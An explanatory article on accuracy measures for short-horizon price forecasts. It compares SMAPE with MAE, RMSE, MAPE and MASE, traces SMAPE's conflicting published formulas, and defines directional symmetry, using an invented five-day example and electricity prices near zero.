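# Forecast accuracy measures for price series: SMAPE, directional symmetry and Theil's U compared

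## What a short-horizon price forecast is scored on

SMAPE, directional symmetry and Theil's U each measure forecast accuracy as a single number, by comparing a set of forecasts with the prices that later occurred. SMAPE, short for symmetric mean absolute percentage error, is the average size of the forecast errors in per cent. Directional symmetry is the percentage of periods in which the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the price change. Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, compares the forecast's errors with those from simply predicting that the price will not change.

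Researchers often report such measures side by side. *ATM Cash demand forecasting in an Indian Bank* (2020) used all three on cash machine withdrawals, with SMAPE as the main score because the machines pay out very different amounts. *Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting* (2014) paired SMAPE with directional symmetry for crude oil prices, and *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026) did much the same for Australian electricity prices. The choice of measure matters because a different forecast can score best on each of the three, even over just five days of prices.

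### Prices, horizons and errors

A price series is a list of prices of one thing in time order, usually at regular intervals, such as a share's daily closing price or the half-hourly price of electricity. The forecast origin is the last price the forecaster knows. A forecast is a number stated at the origin for a later price, and the horizon is the number of periods from the origin to that later price. A short horizon is one to a few periods, whether a period is a minute or a month.

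Once the price arrives, the forecast error is the actual price minus the forecast:

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

where $y_t$ is the actual price in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast of it. A positive error means the forecast was too low. The word implies no blunder. Part of tomorrow's price depends on news that nobody has today, so even the best possible forecast has errors.

A short-horizon price forecast should be scored on prices that were not used to build the model. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any past series perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will forecast well. Forecasters therefore set the model's parameters on the earlier part of the series, the training data, and score the model on the later part, the test data. The test data is typically about a fifth of the whole, according to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting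 textbook. For short horizons, forecasters often also roll the origin forward by forecasting tomorrow's price, adding the actual price to the known data once it is available, and then forecasting the day after. In the textbook's example from the Dow Jones share index, a model with one parameter (the average daily change) had a typical error of 22.5 points on the data used to set the parameter, and 22.7 points when each forecast used only earlier prices. The gap is small with one parameter and tends to grow as parameters are added.

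Test prices can also get into a model by accident, which forecasters call data leakage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes how this happens when someone smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it, so that the training values contain information about later prices. The paper also mentions a one-day-ahead model that needs summary figures for the full day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for an office that works from nine to five it is effectively a same-day model.

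Pretrained forecasting models make this problem harder because their makers train them on huge collections of series, and the user may not know exactly which. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested six families of these models on futures contracts for two American share indices. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan in advance and opened the main test data once, after development had ended. For some models, only part of that test period certainly came after their training data, so Upadhyay added a check on prices from September and October 2026, after the release of every model in the study.

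### Levels, changes and returns

A forecaster can state the same forecast as a price level, a price change or a return. If the price was 100 yesterday and is 102 today, the level is 102, the change is 2, and the return, which is the change as a share of the earlier price, is 2 per cent. Finance studies often use the log return instead, which is the natural logarithm of 102/100, or 1.98 per cent. The two kinds of return are nearly equal for small moves, and log returns are convenient because they add up over successive periods to the log return for the whole period.

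Subtracting yesterday's price from a forecast of today's price gives a forecast of the change. This leaves the error in price units the same but changes the percentage error. If the price rises from 100 yesterday to 102 today and the forecast for today was 101, the error is 1, which is about 1 per cent of the level and 50 per cent of the change.

Scoring forecasts on price levels makes them look better than they are, because today's price is usually close to yesterday's. In Upadhyay's tests, the correlation between forecast and actual price levels exceeded 0.9996 for every model, but the no-change forecast scored higher still. Charts can also mislead, because a line of one-day-ahead no-change forecasts is just the price series shifted a day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines and miss the vertical gap, which is the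 error.

### The no-change forecast

The no-change forecast sets the next price equal to the last observed price. It is also called the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast. It needs only that one price and no model.

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the one before plus a random step that averages zero. No forecast of such a series can beat a forecast of no change except by luck. Prices in busy markets come close to a random walk because traders with good grounds to expect a higher price tomorrow would buy today, pushing the price up now. Tomorrow's price change then comes mostly from news. Prices may also drift slowly upward, but over a few hours or days the drift is tiny next to the random movement.

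In a classic 1983 study of exchange rates, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that a random walk beat economic models at horizons of 1 to 12 months. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) reports a similar result for Bitcoin at short horizons, and notes that Meese and Rogoff had even given the models the true future values of their explanatory variables.

Newer methods still rarely beat a forecast of no change. In Upadhyay's main test, all 160 combinations of model, input form, horizon and market had larger average errors than the no-change forecast, at horizons from 5 minutes to 2 hours. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), a comparison on individual shares, found improvements on the random walk but described them as "sparse and small".

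In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) forecast the rate between the US and Canadian dollars from central-bank news. Their best model's typical error was more than eight times that of a no-change forecast at one hour ahead, and about two and a half times at 24 hours. Some of the gap is probably due to Kodeih and colleagues filling hours without a quotation, weekends included, with the last known rate, which makes the one-hour no-change forecast exactly right in those hours.

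A no-change forecast can be beaten on some price series. In the textbook's Dow Jones example, which looks up to 42 days ahead, a forecast that continued the average past drift had smaller errors than the no-change forecast. Electricity prices follow daily and weekly patterns, so *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* used the price at the same half-hour one week earlier as its simple baseline.

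### Five days, three forecasters

The following prices are invented. The last known price is 100. Three forecasters, A, B and C, each forecast the price one day ahead for five days, knowing the previous day's actual price each time. Errors are in brackets.

| Day | Actual price | A | B | C | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 101.8 (+0.2) | 107 (−5) | 99 (+3) | 100 (+2) |
| 2 | 101 | 102.2 (−1.2) | 96 (+5) | 104 (−3) | 102 (−1) |
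| 3 | 103 | 103 (0) | 108 (−5) | 100 (+3) | 101 (+2) |
| 4 | 102 | 103.2 (−1.2) | 97 (+5) | 105 (−3) | 103 (−1) |
| 5 | 112 | 101.9 (+10.1) | 105 (+7) | 109 (+3) | 102 (+10) |

The price barely moves for four days, then jumps by 10 on the fifth. Forecast A is close on the first four days but misses the jump. Forecast B is off by 5 on each of the first four days and by 7 on the fifth. Forecast C is off by exactly 3 every day.

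### Averaging the errors

A plain average of the errors can understate how far off a forecast was, because misses in opposite directions cancel. C's errors average 0.6, though each was at least 3 in absolute value. The usual solution is to average the absolute or squared errors instead.

Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs. With $n$ forecasts,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t|$$

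A's absolute errors add up to 12.7, so A's MAE is 12.7/5 = 2.54. C's is 3, and that of the no-change forecast 3.2.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the result back to the units of the price:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}$$

Squaring gives large errors far more weight. The fifth day accounts for 102.01 of A's total squared error of 104.93, and A's RMSE is 4.58. C's errors are all the same size, so its RMSE equals its MAE of 3. A therefore does better than C on MAE but much worse on RMSE. The best forecast also depends on the measure. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected MAE should state the median of the possible prices, the value that the actual price is equally likely to fall above or below. One who wants the lowest expected RMSE should state the mean, which a small chance of a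 big jump pulls upwards.

Both measures are in the units of the price, so they are unsuitable for comparisons across series. An error of 3 is large for a share priced at 20 but trivial for an index at 5,000. This difference in scale can distort the results of a whole study. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites a re-examination of a forecasting competition in which five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings.

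Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) removes the units by taking each absolute error as a percentage of the actual price:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|}$$

A's error on day 5 is 10.1/112, or 9.0 per cent, and A's MAPE over the five days is 2.3 per cent. Dividing by the actual value inflates the error when that value is near zero and leaves MAPE undefined when it is zero. This is seldom a problem for share prices, but electricity prices can fall to zero and returns often do. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) uses monthly returns on Disney shares, which include exact zeros and negative values, to show how percentage measures fail. MAPE also changes if the forecast and the actual price are swapped. A forecast of 150 for a price that turns out to be 100 counts as a 50 per cent error, while a forecast of 100 for a price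 that turns out to be 150 counts as 33 per cent.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the replacement. It divides the MAE by the average one-step error that the no-change forecast made on the training data. With $m$ training prices $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m}|y_i - y_{i-1}|}$$

MASE has no units, and zero prices cause no problem unless the training prices never moved. A value below 1 means that the errors were smaller, on average, than the one-step moves in the training data. It does not show whether the forecast beat a no-change forecast over the test period. Suppose the price had moved by 2 a day on average before the example begins. A's MASE would then be 2.54/2 = 1.27, even though its MAE over the five test days is lower than that of the no-change forecast. The discrepancy grows at longer horizons. In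 the Dow Jones example, the no-change forecast itself has a MASE of 3.32, because its errors over up to 42 days are divided by the average one-day move. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) adds that two methods with different training periods get different denominators, and so prefers relative MAE, the ratio of a forecast's MAE to that of a naive forecast. For A, that ratio is 2.54/3.2, or 0.79, over the five test days with no change as the naive forecast.

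Sometimes one method scores best on every measure. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) scored seven methods on 18 months of the US–Canadian dollar rate, and the no-change forecast had the lowest MAE, RMSE, MAPE and SMAPE. Second place depended on the measure, going to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on MAE and to linear regression on RMSE. Agyekum and colleagues conclude from a statistical test on squared errors that linear regression beat the no-change forecast, but their own figures contradict this, since linear regression had an RMSE of 0.0197 and the no-change forecast 0.0158.

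In the five-day example, A scores best on SMAPE, B on directional symmetry and C on Theil's U. SMAPE treats a forecast as accurate when its errors are small relative to the price. Directional symmetry treats it as accurate when it gets the direction right, which is what matters to a trader choosing between buying and selling. *High performance stock index trading via neural networks and trees* points out that forecasts with smaller errors can still lead to nothing but losing trades. Theil's U credits a forecast only for how much it improves on the price everyone already knows.

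## SMAPE: accuracy as percentage error

SMAPE takes each forecast error as a percentage of the average of the actual and forecast prices, and then averages those percentages:

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{200\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

SMAPE multiplies by 200 instead of the usual 100 because it divides by the sum of the predicted and actual prices, not their average. On day 5 of the five-day example, forecaster A predicted 101.9 and the price was 112. The error is 10.1 and the average of the two prices is 106.95, so that day's term is 9.44 per cent. A's terms for the first four days are 0.20, 1.18, 0 and 1.17 per cent, so A's five-day average is 2.40 per cent.

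| Forecast | SMAPE (%) | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| C | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| No change | 3.05 | 2.96 |
| B | 5.22 | 5.17 |

Forecast A ranks first because it was close on four of the five days. Forecast C missed by 3 every day, but its SMAPE terms range from 2.99 per cent on day 1, when the price was 102, down to 2.71 per cent on day 5, when the price was 112. MAPE, which divides by the actual price alone, ranks the four forecasts in the same order and gives nearly the same figures.

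### Why forecasters adopted it

SMAPE has no units, so a forecaster can average it over series with very different price levels. No term can exceed 200 per cent, because the gap between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. If someone types 1,020 instead of 102 as the forecast for a price of 102, the MAPE term is 900 per cent and the SMAPE term is 164 per cent. People with no statistical training can also understand an average error of 2.4 per cent.

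The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong proposed the formula in a 1985 book because of a bias in MAPE. If prices cannot be negative, the lowest possible forecast is zero, which is wrong by 100 per cent, while a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. As a result, Tofallis (2015) explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those that forecast too low. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, read Armstrong as wanting the two extremes to count equally. SMAPE achieves this, since a forecast of zero scores 200 per cent and an enormous forecast scores almost 200.

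SMAPE's advocates still make this argument. Infor's *Error Analysis*, a manual page for business planning software, recommends SMAPE for choosing the best of several forecasting methods, on the grounds that it is fair to methods that tend to forecast too high and to those that tend to forecast too low.

SMAPE owes much of its popularity to Spyros Makridakis, who organised a series of large forecasting competitions. In a working paper, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, Makridakis judged the main measures by two statistical criteria and two based on users' needs, and preferred SMAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a particular method. But he also concluded that no measure is better than all the others, and for comparing a method with a benchmark he preferred the difference between their MAPEs.

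SMAPE was a main measure in the third competition, M3, whose results Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000. A simple method called Theta came first with a SMAPE of 13.01 per cent. On MAPE, a commercial program called ForecastX would have beaten it by 17.35 per cent to 17.42. The fourth competition, M4, ran in 2018 on 100,000 series. The organisers ranked the forecasts by an "overall weighted average", or OWA, and showed SMAPE and MASE alongside it, according to MOFC's *M4 competition* page. OWA is the average of a method's SMAPE and MASE, each divided by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, so SMAPE determined half of the ranking.

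There is also a mathematical argument for the formula. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen (2014), in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, asked why anyone should divide by the average of the two values and not, say, by the larger one. They treat the measured value and the forecast as two approximations of a true value that nobody knows, and look for the smallest relative error $\varepsilon$ that would make both consistent with the same true value $v$. If $x$ is the smaller of the two and $y$ the larger, $v$ can be at most $x/(1-\varepsilon)$ and must be at least $y/(1+\varepsilon)$. These limits meet when

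$$\varepsilon = \frac{y-x}{x+y}$$

which is half of a SMAPE term before conversion to a percentage. For 90 and 110, $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent and the common value is 100. The argument suits physical measurements better than market prices. A thermometer reading is an approximation, but the closing price of a share is a recorded fact, and it is hard to see why the forecast should share the blame for the gap.

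### One name, several formulas

In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces the SMAPE formula through two decades of publications and finds mistakes in most of them. Armstrong called it the "adjusted MAPE" and left the absolute-value signs out of the denominator. Benito Flores halved the measure in 1986. Makridakis (1993), in *Accuracy measures*, named it the "symmetric MAPE" and used the absolute value of the sum of the actual and forecast values in the denominator, without crediting Armstrong. The M3 paper returned to Armstrong's denominator, also without credit. In an unpublished 2004 paper, Zhuo Chen and Yuhong Yang took the absolute values of the actual and forecast values separately.

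When every price and forecast is positive, the versions differ only in the factor of two in Flores's and the missing multiplier of 100 in Chen and Yang's. The other differences matter when a value is negative. The last column below gives each version's score for a forecast of 10 when the actual price is −20.

| Version | One term | True range | Price −20, forecast 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | $\frac{200\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert}{y+\hat{y}}$ | unlimited in both directions | −600 |
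| Flores (1986) | $\frac{100\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert}{y+\hat{y}}$ | unlimited in both directions | −300 |
| Makridakis (1993) | $\frac{200\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert}{\lvert y+\hat{y}\rvert}$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 600 |
| M3 (2000) | $\frac{200\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert}{y+\hat{y}}$ | unlimited in both directions | −600 |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | $\frac{2\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert}{\lvert y\rvert+\lvert\hat{y}\rvert}$ | 0 to 2 | 2 |

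Armstrong gave the range as 0 to 200, Flores gave 100 as the maximum, and the M3 paper gave −200 to 200. All three were wrong, because the sum in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero when the price and the forecast have opposite signs. Hyndman suggests that Armstrong had not considered negative data. Only Chen and Yang stated their range correctly. Their formula, multiplied by 100, is the formula at the head of this section. Hyndman calls it the most sensible version for anyone who insists on using SMAPE.

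The M3 data were all positive, but some of the forecasts were not, so the choice of formula affected the published results. Hyndman could not reproduce those results with any of the definitions. Recalculating Theta's SMAPE from the archived forecasts with absolute values gives 12.76 per cent, compared with the published 13.01.

Hyndman made an error too. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, written with Anne Koehler, described the asymmetry of MAPE the wrong way round, which he attributes to confusion over whether a forecast that is too high gives a positive or a negative error. He retold the history in a magazine article, *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025), forty years after Armstrong's book.

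Researchers still use versions of SMAPE that differ by a factor of two. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) divides the absolute error by the sum of the absolute actual and forecast values and multiplies by 100, so scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. However, the paper's text describes the denominator as the average of the two values, which would double the scores. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) uses a version with a maximum of 2, or 200 per cent. Forecaster A would score 1.20 per cent by the first paper's formula and 2.40 per cent by Kolassa's.

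The discrepancy does not change rankings within a single table. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of company results such as revenue and earnings. Professional analysts had an overall SMAPE of 17.14 per cent, against 17.49 per cent for the best of four AI research agents, and halving every score would leave the analysts ahead. But a reader who compares 17 per cent in one paper with 10 per cent in another needs to check both formulas first, because the forecast with the higher score may be more accurate.

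### Errors above and below the price

SMAPE is called "symmetric" because swapping the forecast and the actual price leaves it unchanged, whereas MAPE changes. A forecast of 150 for a price of 100 gives a SMAPE of 40 per cent, and so does a forecast of 100 for a price of 150.

Most people would expect a different kind of symmetry, in which forecasts equally far above and below the same price get the same score. MAPE has this property and SMAPE lacks it. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, showed that SMAPE is far from symmetric in this sense, especially when errors are large. If the price is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 are both off by 10. SMAPE divides the first error by 105 and the second by 95:

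$$\frac{200\times 10}{100+110}=9.52 \qquad\qquad \frac{200\times 10}{100+90}=10.53$$

When a high forecast and a low forecast miss by the same amount, the low one gets the worse score because it makes the denominator smaller. If the actual price is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40 per cent and a forecast of 50 scores 66.7 per cent. Goodwin and Lawton also found that a larger absolute error can sometimes go with a lower SMAPE. For instance, a forecast of 160 scores 46.2 per cent, which is better than the forecast of 50, even though it misses by 60 rather than 50.

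SMAPE's defenders can reply that prices are better compared by ratio than by difference. An investor whose shares halve in value needs them to double to get back to the start, so there is a good case for treating a forecast of twice the price and a forecast of half the price as equally wrong. SMAPE does exactly this. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual price, so that $\hat{y}=y\,e^{x}$. For positive prices, the price $y$ then cancels out of the SMAPE term:

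$$\frac{2|y-\hat{y}|}{y+\hat{y}}=\frac{2|1-e^{x}|}{1+e^{x}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $e^{-x/2}$ gives

$$\frac{2\,|e^{x/2}-e^{-x/2}|}{e^{x/2}+e^{-x/2}}=2\tanh\!\left(\frac{|x|}{2}\right)$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off towards 1. Only the size of $x$ appears in the result, and its sign does not matter. Doubling makes $x$ equal to 0.693 and halving makes it −0.693, so with a price of 100 the forecasts of 200 and 50 both score 66.7 per cent. MAPE gives them 100 and 50.

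The two sides disagree about which errors count as equal, and arithmetic cannot settle that. Goodwin and Lawton's view suits a trader who gains or loses a fixed sum for each euro of error, while SMAPE suits an investor who thinks in returns. Hyndman, who reports the example of 110 and 90 on Hyndsight, finds the argument unhelpful because the answer depends on the problem.

SMAPE's asymmetry between forecasts that are too high and too low hardly matters for short-horizon forecasts of shares or currencies, because the errors are small. If the price is 100, a forecast of 101 scores 0.995 per cent and a forecast of 99 scores 1.005 per cent.

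Small errors also give SMAPE a simple interpretation. When $x$ is close to zero, $2\tanh(|x|/2)$ is almost exactly $|x|$, and $x$ is the forecast log return minus the actual log return, since both start from the same last known price. The SMAPE of a set of price forecasts is therefore very nearly the mean absolute error of the log returns they imply, in percentage points. In the five-day example the two agree to two decimal places for all four forecasts, even with the jump on day 5. (SMAPE calculated on the returns themselves is another matter, since returns are often close to zero.)

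A forecaster who wants the lowest expected SMAPE should therefore choose a value close to the median of the possible prices, as for MAE, but only if those prices are fairly close together. Kreinovich and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the best single value to compare with two others is always their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose the price is equally likely to be 50 or 200. The geometric mean is 100, which scores 66.7 per cent either way. A forecast of 50 scores 0 or 120 per cent, an average of 60, and so does a forecast of 200. The geometric mean is the worst forecast between the two possible prices because the tanh curve levels off, so a very large error half the time gives a lower average SMAPE than a moderate error every time.

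### Prices near or below zero

The advantages of SMAPE described so far depend on prices staying well above zero, and electricity prices often do not. Power is expensive to store and supply must match demand at every moment, so a windy night with little demand can push the price to zero or below. When the price is negative, producers pay to have their power taken away. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) describes short-lived spikes of up to two orders of magnitude, and negative prices in some markets. It also notes that renewable producers in Germany can lose subsidy when the price stays negative for six hours in a row, so forecasts of negative prices have financial value.

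SMAPE works badly in hours when the price is negative or close to zero. If the actual price is exactly zero, every nonzero forecast scores 200 per cent, whether it was 0.01 or 500. A forecast of zero gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the price is negative and the forecast positive, the error equals the sum of their absolute values, so the score is again 200 per cent however small the miss. The problem is milder when the price is just above zero, but small misses can still produce high scores.

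The effect on a comparison can be large. Here are invented prices for four hours, in euros per megawatt-hour, and two forecasts of them, with the SMAPE term for each hour in brackets.

| Actual price | Forecast P | Forecast Q |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 (13.3) | 50 (46.2) |
| 20 | 25 (22.2) | 22 (9.5) |
| 1 | 4 (120) | 1.2 (18.2) |
| −5 | 3 (200) | −4 (22.2) |

P has an MAE of 6.5 euros and Q one of 8.3, so P is more accurate in euros. But SMAPE ranks Q first, at 24.0 per cent against 88.9 for P. Two cheap hours account for nine-tenths of P's score, and Q's error of 30 euros in the expensive hour counts for less than P's error of 3 euros when the price was 1. The SMAPE ranking would be of little use to a factory that buys the same amount of power every hour.

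SMAPE can also rank forecasts of real prices differently from MAE and RMSE. Hornek and colleagues forecast the 24 hourly prices of the following day for five European markets, including Germany and France, throughout 2024. Among their three simple baselines, repeating the price from the same hour of the previous day was best on MAE and RMSE. On SMAPE, the best was repeating the last known price for all 24 hours, which gives a forecast with no daily pattern. Among the pretrained models, the Chronos Bolt models did well on MAE and RMSE, but a different family, Time-MoE, had lower SMAPE. MSTL, a statistical method that models daily and weekly cycles, was strong on all three measures, so the study's overall conclusion did not depend on SMAPE.

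### Proposed repairs

One repair is to add an amount to the denominator to keep it away from zero, as Chen and Yang proposed in the same 2004 paper. Adding 20, for example, would reduce forecast P's term for the hour priced at 1 from 120 to 24 per cent. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi accept that this stops zeros from inflating the score, but point out that it leaves the asymmetry in place. The score also depends on how much the forecaster chooses to add. In a 2025 issue of the practitioners' magazine Foresight, Slawek Smyl proposed a "Sparse-Proof" version for series with many zeros as well as series with large values. It assumes that neither forecasts nor actual values are negative, so it would not solve the problem with electricity prices.

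Chen and colleagues remove the price from the denominator. They divide the absolute error by the sum of that error and the absolute error of a benchmark, such as the no-change forecast. Each term then lies between 0 and 1, and negative prices cause no problem. They average the terms and convert the average $m$ into $m/(1-m)$, which they call UMBRAE. A value below 1 means the forecast did better than the benchmark. With no change as the benchmark, A scores 0.51 in the five-day example and C scores 1.42, although C beats the no-change forecast on SMAPE. C had a larger error than the no-change forecast on four of the five days, and because each term is capped, its much smaller error on day 5 cannot make up for them. UMBRAE measures improvement on a benchmark, as Theil's U does, rather than percentage error.

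Tofallis proposed using the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual price, the same $x$ as in the tanh formula. As with SMAPE, a forecast of twice the actual price counts the same as a forecast of half, but the score does not level off as the error grows. The log ratio also has a sign, so its average shows whether the forecasts ran high or low. A model fitted by minimising the squares of these log ratios estimates the geometric mean of the possible prices, whereas one fitted by minimising MAPE does not estimate any simple statistic. In simulations where the scatter of the data grew with their level, Tofallis found the log ratio far better than MAPE at picking the right model. Share prices scatter in roughly this way, since an index at 5,000 moves by more points a day than it did at 500.

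The log ratio is the cleanest fix for positive prices, but negative numbers have no logarithm. To reduce electricity price spikes before fitting a model, Maciejowska and colleagues list several transformations, including the area hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values but also accepts zero and negative ones. Arias et al., in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, start from an existing measure that takes the arctangent of the percentage error, so the result stays finite even when division by zero makes the percentage error infinite. When used to train deep learning models, their smoother version cut the mean absolute error by up to 42 per cent compared with the earlier measure, but it requires the user to supply suitable bounds for the data.

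Some forecasters would rather drop SMAPE than fix it. Kolassa calls it "either unnecessary or dangerous". Much of Kolassa's case concerns sales counts. If a product sells nothing on most days, the forecast with the best expected SMAPE is zero, which is useless. But the description also fits prices. SMAPE is unnecessary for shares and currencies, where MAPE gives almost the same figures and is easier to explain, and dangerous for electricity, where it can reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to the cost of the errors.

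Hyndman and Koehler had already advised against every measure used in M3 when they proposed MASE. On his blog, Hyndsight, Hyndman recommends MAPE where it makes sense and MASE otherwise. He sees little reason to use SMAPE except to compare a new method with the published M3 scores. He adds that even this comparison doesn't require SMAPE, because the original M3 forecasts are freely available and anyone can score them again with a different measure.

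## Directional symmetry: accuracy as the right direction

For $n$ forecasts, directional symmetry (DS) is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t$$

where $d_t$ is 1 if the forecast change and the actual change in period $t$ have the same sign, and 0 if they have different signs. Higher is better, and the size of the error makes no difference. Forecaster A, who has the lowest SMAPE in the five-day example, expected the price to move the wrong way on three of the five days.

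### The case for scoring direction

Some decisions depend only on whether the price will rise or fall. On day 1 of the example, the price rose from 100 to 102. B had forecast 107 and C 99, so C's error was smaller. But a trader who followed C would have sold just before the price rose, while one who followed B would have bought.

Christoffersen and Diebold (2001), in *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, give the textbook example of currency trading. A trader who expects the dollar to rise against the yen next month sells yen for dollars, whatever the size of the expected rise. They say only that this may be profitable, because interest, trading costs and the size of the moves also matter.

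*Hybrid modeling approaches for agricultural commodity prices* cites Niu and Xu's argument that non-linear models should be judged by whether they predict the right direction, not by measures of error size such as RMSE and MAPE. The study itself reports both kinds of measure.

An early source for DS is *INFFC data analysis*, a conference paper that Radu Drossu and Zoran Obradovic published in 1997. Tay and Cao (2001) used DS in *Application of support vector machines in financial time series forecasting* to compare a standard neural network with a support vector machine on five futures contracts traded in Chicago. A support vector machine, as used here, fits a curve while ignoring errors below a chosen size. It did better than the neural network on DS, a weighted version of DS and two measures of error size.

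Cao and Tay (2001) got a less clear result for the S&P 500 share index in *Financial Forecasting Using Support Vector Machines*. They fitted both methods to prices from 1993 and 1994 and tested them on about 200 days of 1995. The support vector machine had a DS of 95.6 per cent on the training data but only 47.7 per cent on the test data. Two versions of the neural network scored 49.2 and 49.7 per cent on the test data, so the best and worst results differed by about four days. With three more inputs, the support vector machine came first with a DS of only 46.2 per cent. Cao and Tay conclude that the support vector machine forecasts better, and its errors on the test data were smaller, but the DS figures are no evidence that any of the methods could predict direction.

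### Two definitions of the forecast change

The actual change is always today's price minus yesterday's. For the forecast change, researchers use two different formulas. The first subtracts yesterday's actual price from the forecast, so a hit requires

$$(\hat{y}_t-y_{t-1})(y_t-y_{t-1})>0$$

The second subtracts the previous forecast:

$$(\hat{y}_t-\hat{y}_{t-1})(y_t-y_{t-1})>0$$

In both formulas, the product is positive when the two changes have the same sign. The second formula requires a previous forecast, so in the five-day example it can be applied only to days 2 to 5.

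| Day | Actual change | A, from last price | B, from last price | C, from last price | A, from last forecast | B, from last forecast | C, from last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.8 | +7 | −1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | −1 | +0.2 | −6 | +2 | +0.4 | −11 | +5 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | +7 | −1 | +0.8 | +12 | −4 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.2 | −6 | +2 | +0.2 | −11 | +5 |
| 5 | +10 | −0.1 | +3 | +7 | −1.3 | +8 | +4 |
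| Hits | | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Under the first definition, B scores 100 per cent, A 40 and C 20. Under the second, B still scores 100, but A and C both score 25.

The second definition can count a perfect forecast as a miss. Suppose a forecaster predicted a price of 101 for today, the actual price was 105, and the forecaster now predicts 103 for tomorrow. The forecast rose from 101 to 103, although the forecaster expects the price to fall from 105. If tomorrow's price is exactly 103, the second definition still counts a miss, because the forecast rose while the price fell.

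It also gives odd results for the no-change forecast, which always equals the last price. The difference between two successive forecasts is then yesterday's price change, so DS is the percentage of days on which the price moved in the same direction as the day before. In the example the direction alternates, so the no-change forecast scores 0 out of 4. In a long, steady rise it would score close to 100 per cent. Any model whose forecasts stay close to the last price has the same problem.

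The first definition is therefore better for one-step forecasts with a rolling origin. The second makes sense when all the forecasts come from a single origin, such as forecasts made at noon for one, two and three o'clock. The difference between the two o'clock and three o'clock forecasts is then a forecast of the change between those times.

The name of the measure does not show which definition a study used. *Stock health analysis and forecasting using risk-adjusted metrics* defines "mean directional accuracy" by comparing the forecast with the last actual price. The software package yohou uses the same name for a score that compares each forecast with the previous forecast. Cao and Tay used the second definition, as did *ATM Cash demand forecasting in an Indian Bank*.

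Some forecasters apply DS to returns instead of prices. Cao and Tay's models forecast the percentage change in the index over the next five days, and their DS measures whether that percentage went up or down from one day to the next. A fall from 3 to 1 per cent counts as a downward move, even though the index rose over both five-day periods. This version of DS does not measure whether a model predicts the sign of the return, which a trader needs when deciding whether to buy.

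### Unchanged prices and unchanged forecasts

If either the price or the forecast stays the same, the product in the formula is zero, so the formula needs a rule for ties. Cao and Tay used "≥ 0", which counts a tie as a hit. *A visual big data system for the prediction of weather-related variables* (2025) still uses this rule. The cash machine study required the product to be above zero, which makes every tie a miss. Under that rule, a random forest had the best DS. It also had the best SMAPE, while neural networks had the best Theil's U.

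Under the first definition, the no-change forecast scores 100 per cent if ties count as hits and 0 if they count as misses, because its forecast change is zero every day. Neither score is meaningful, since a forecast of no change gives a trader no reason to buy or sell.

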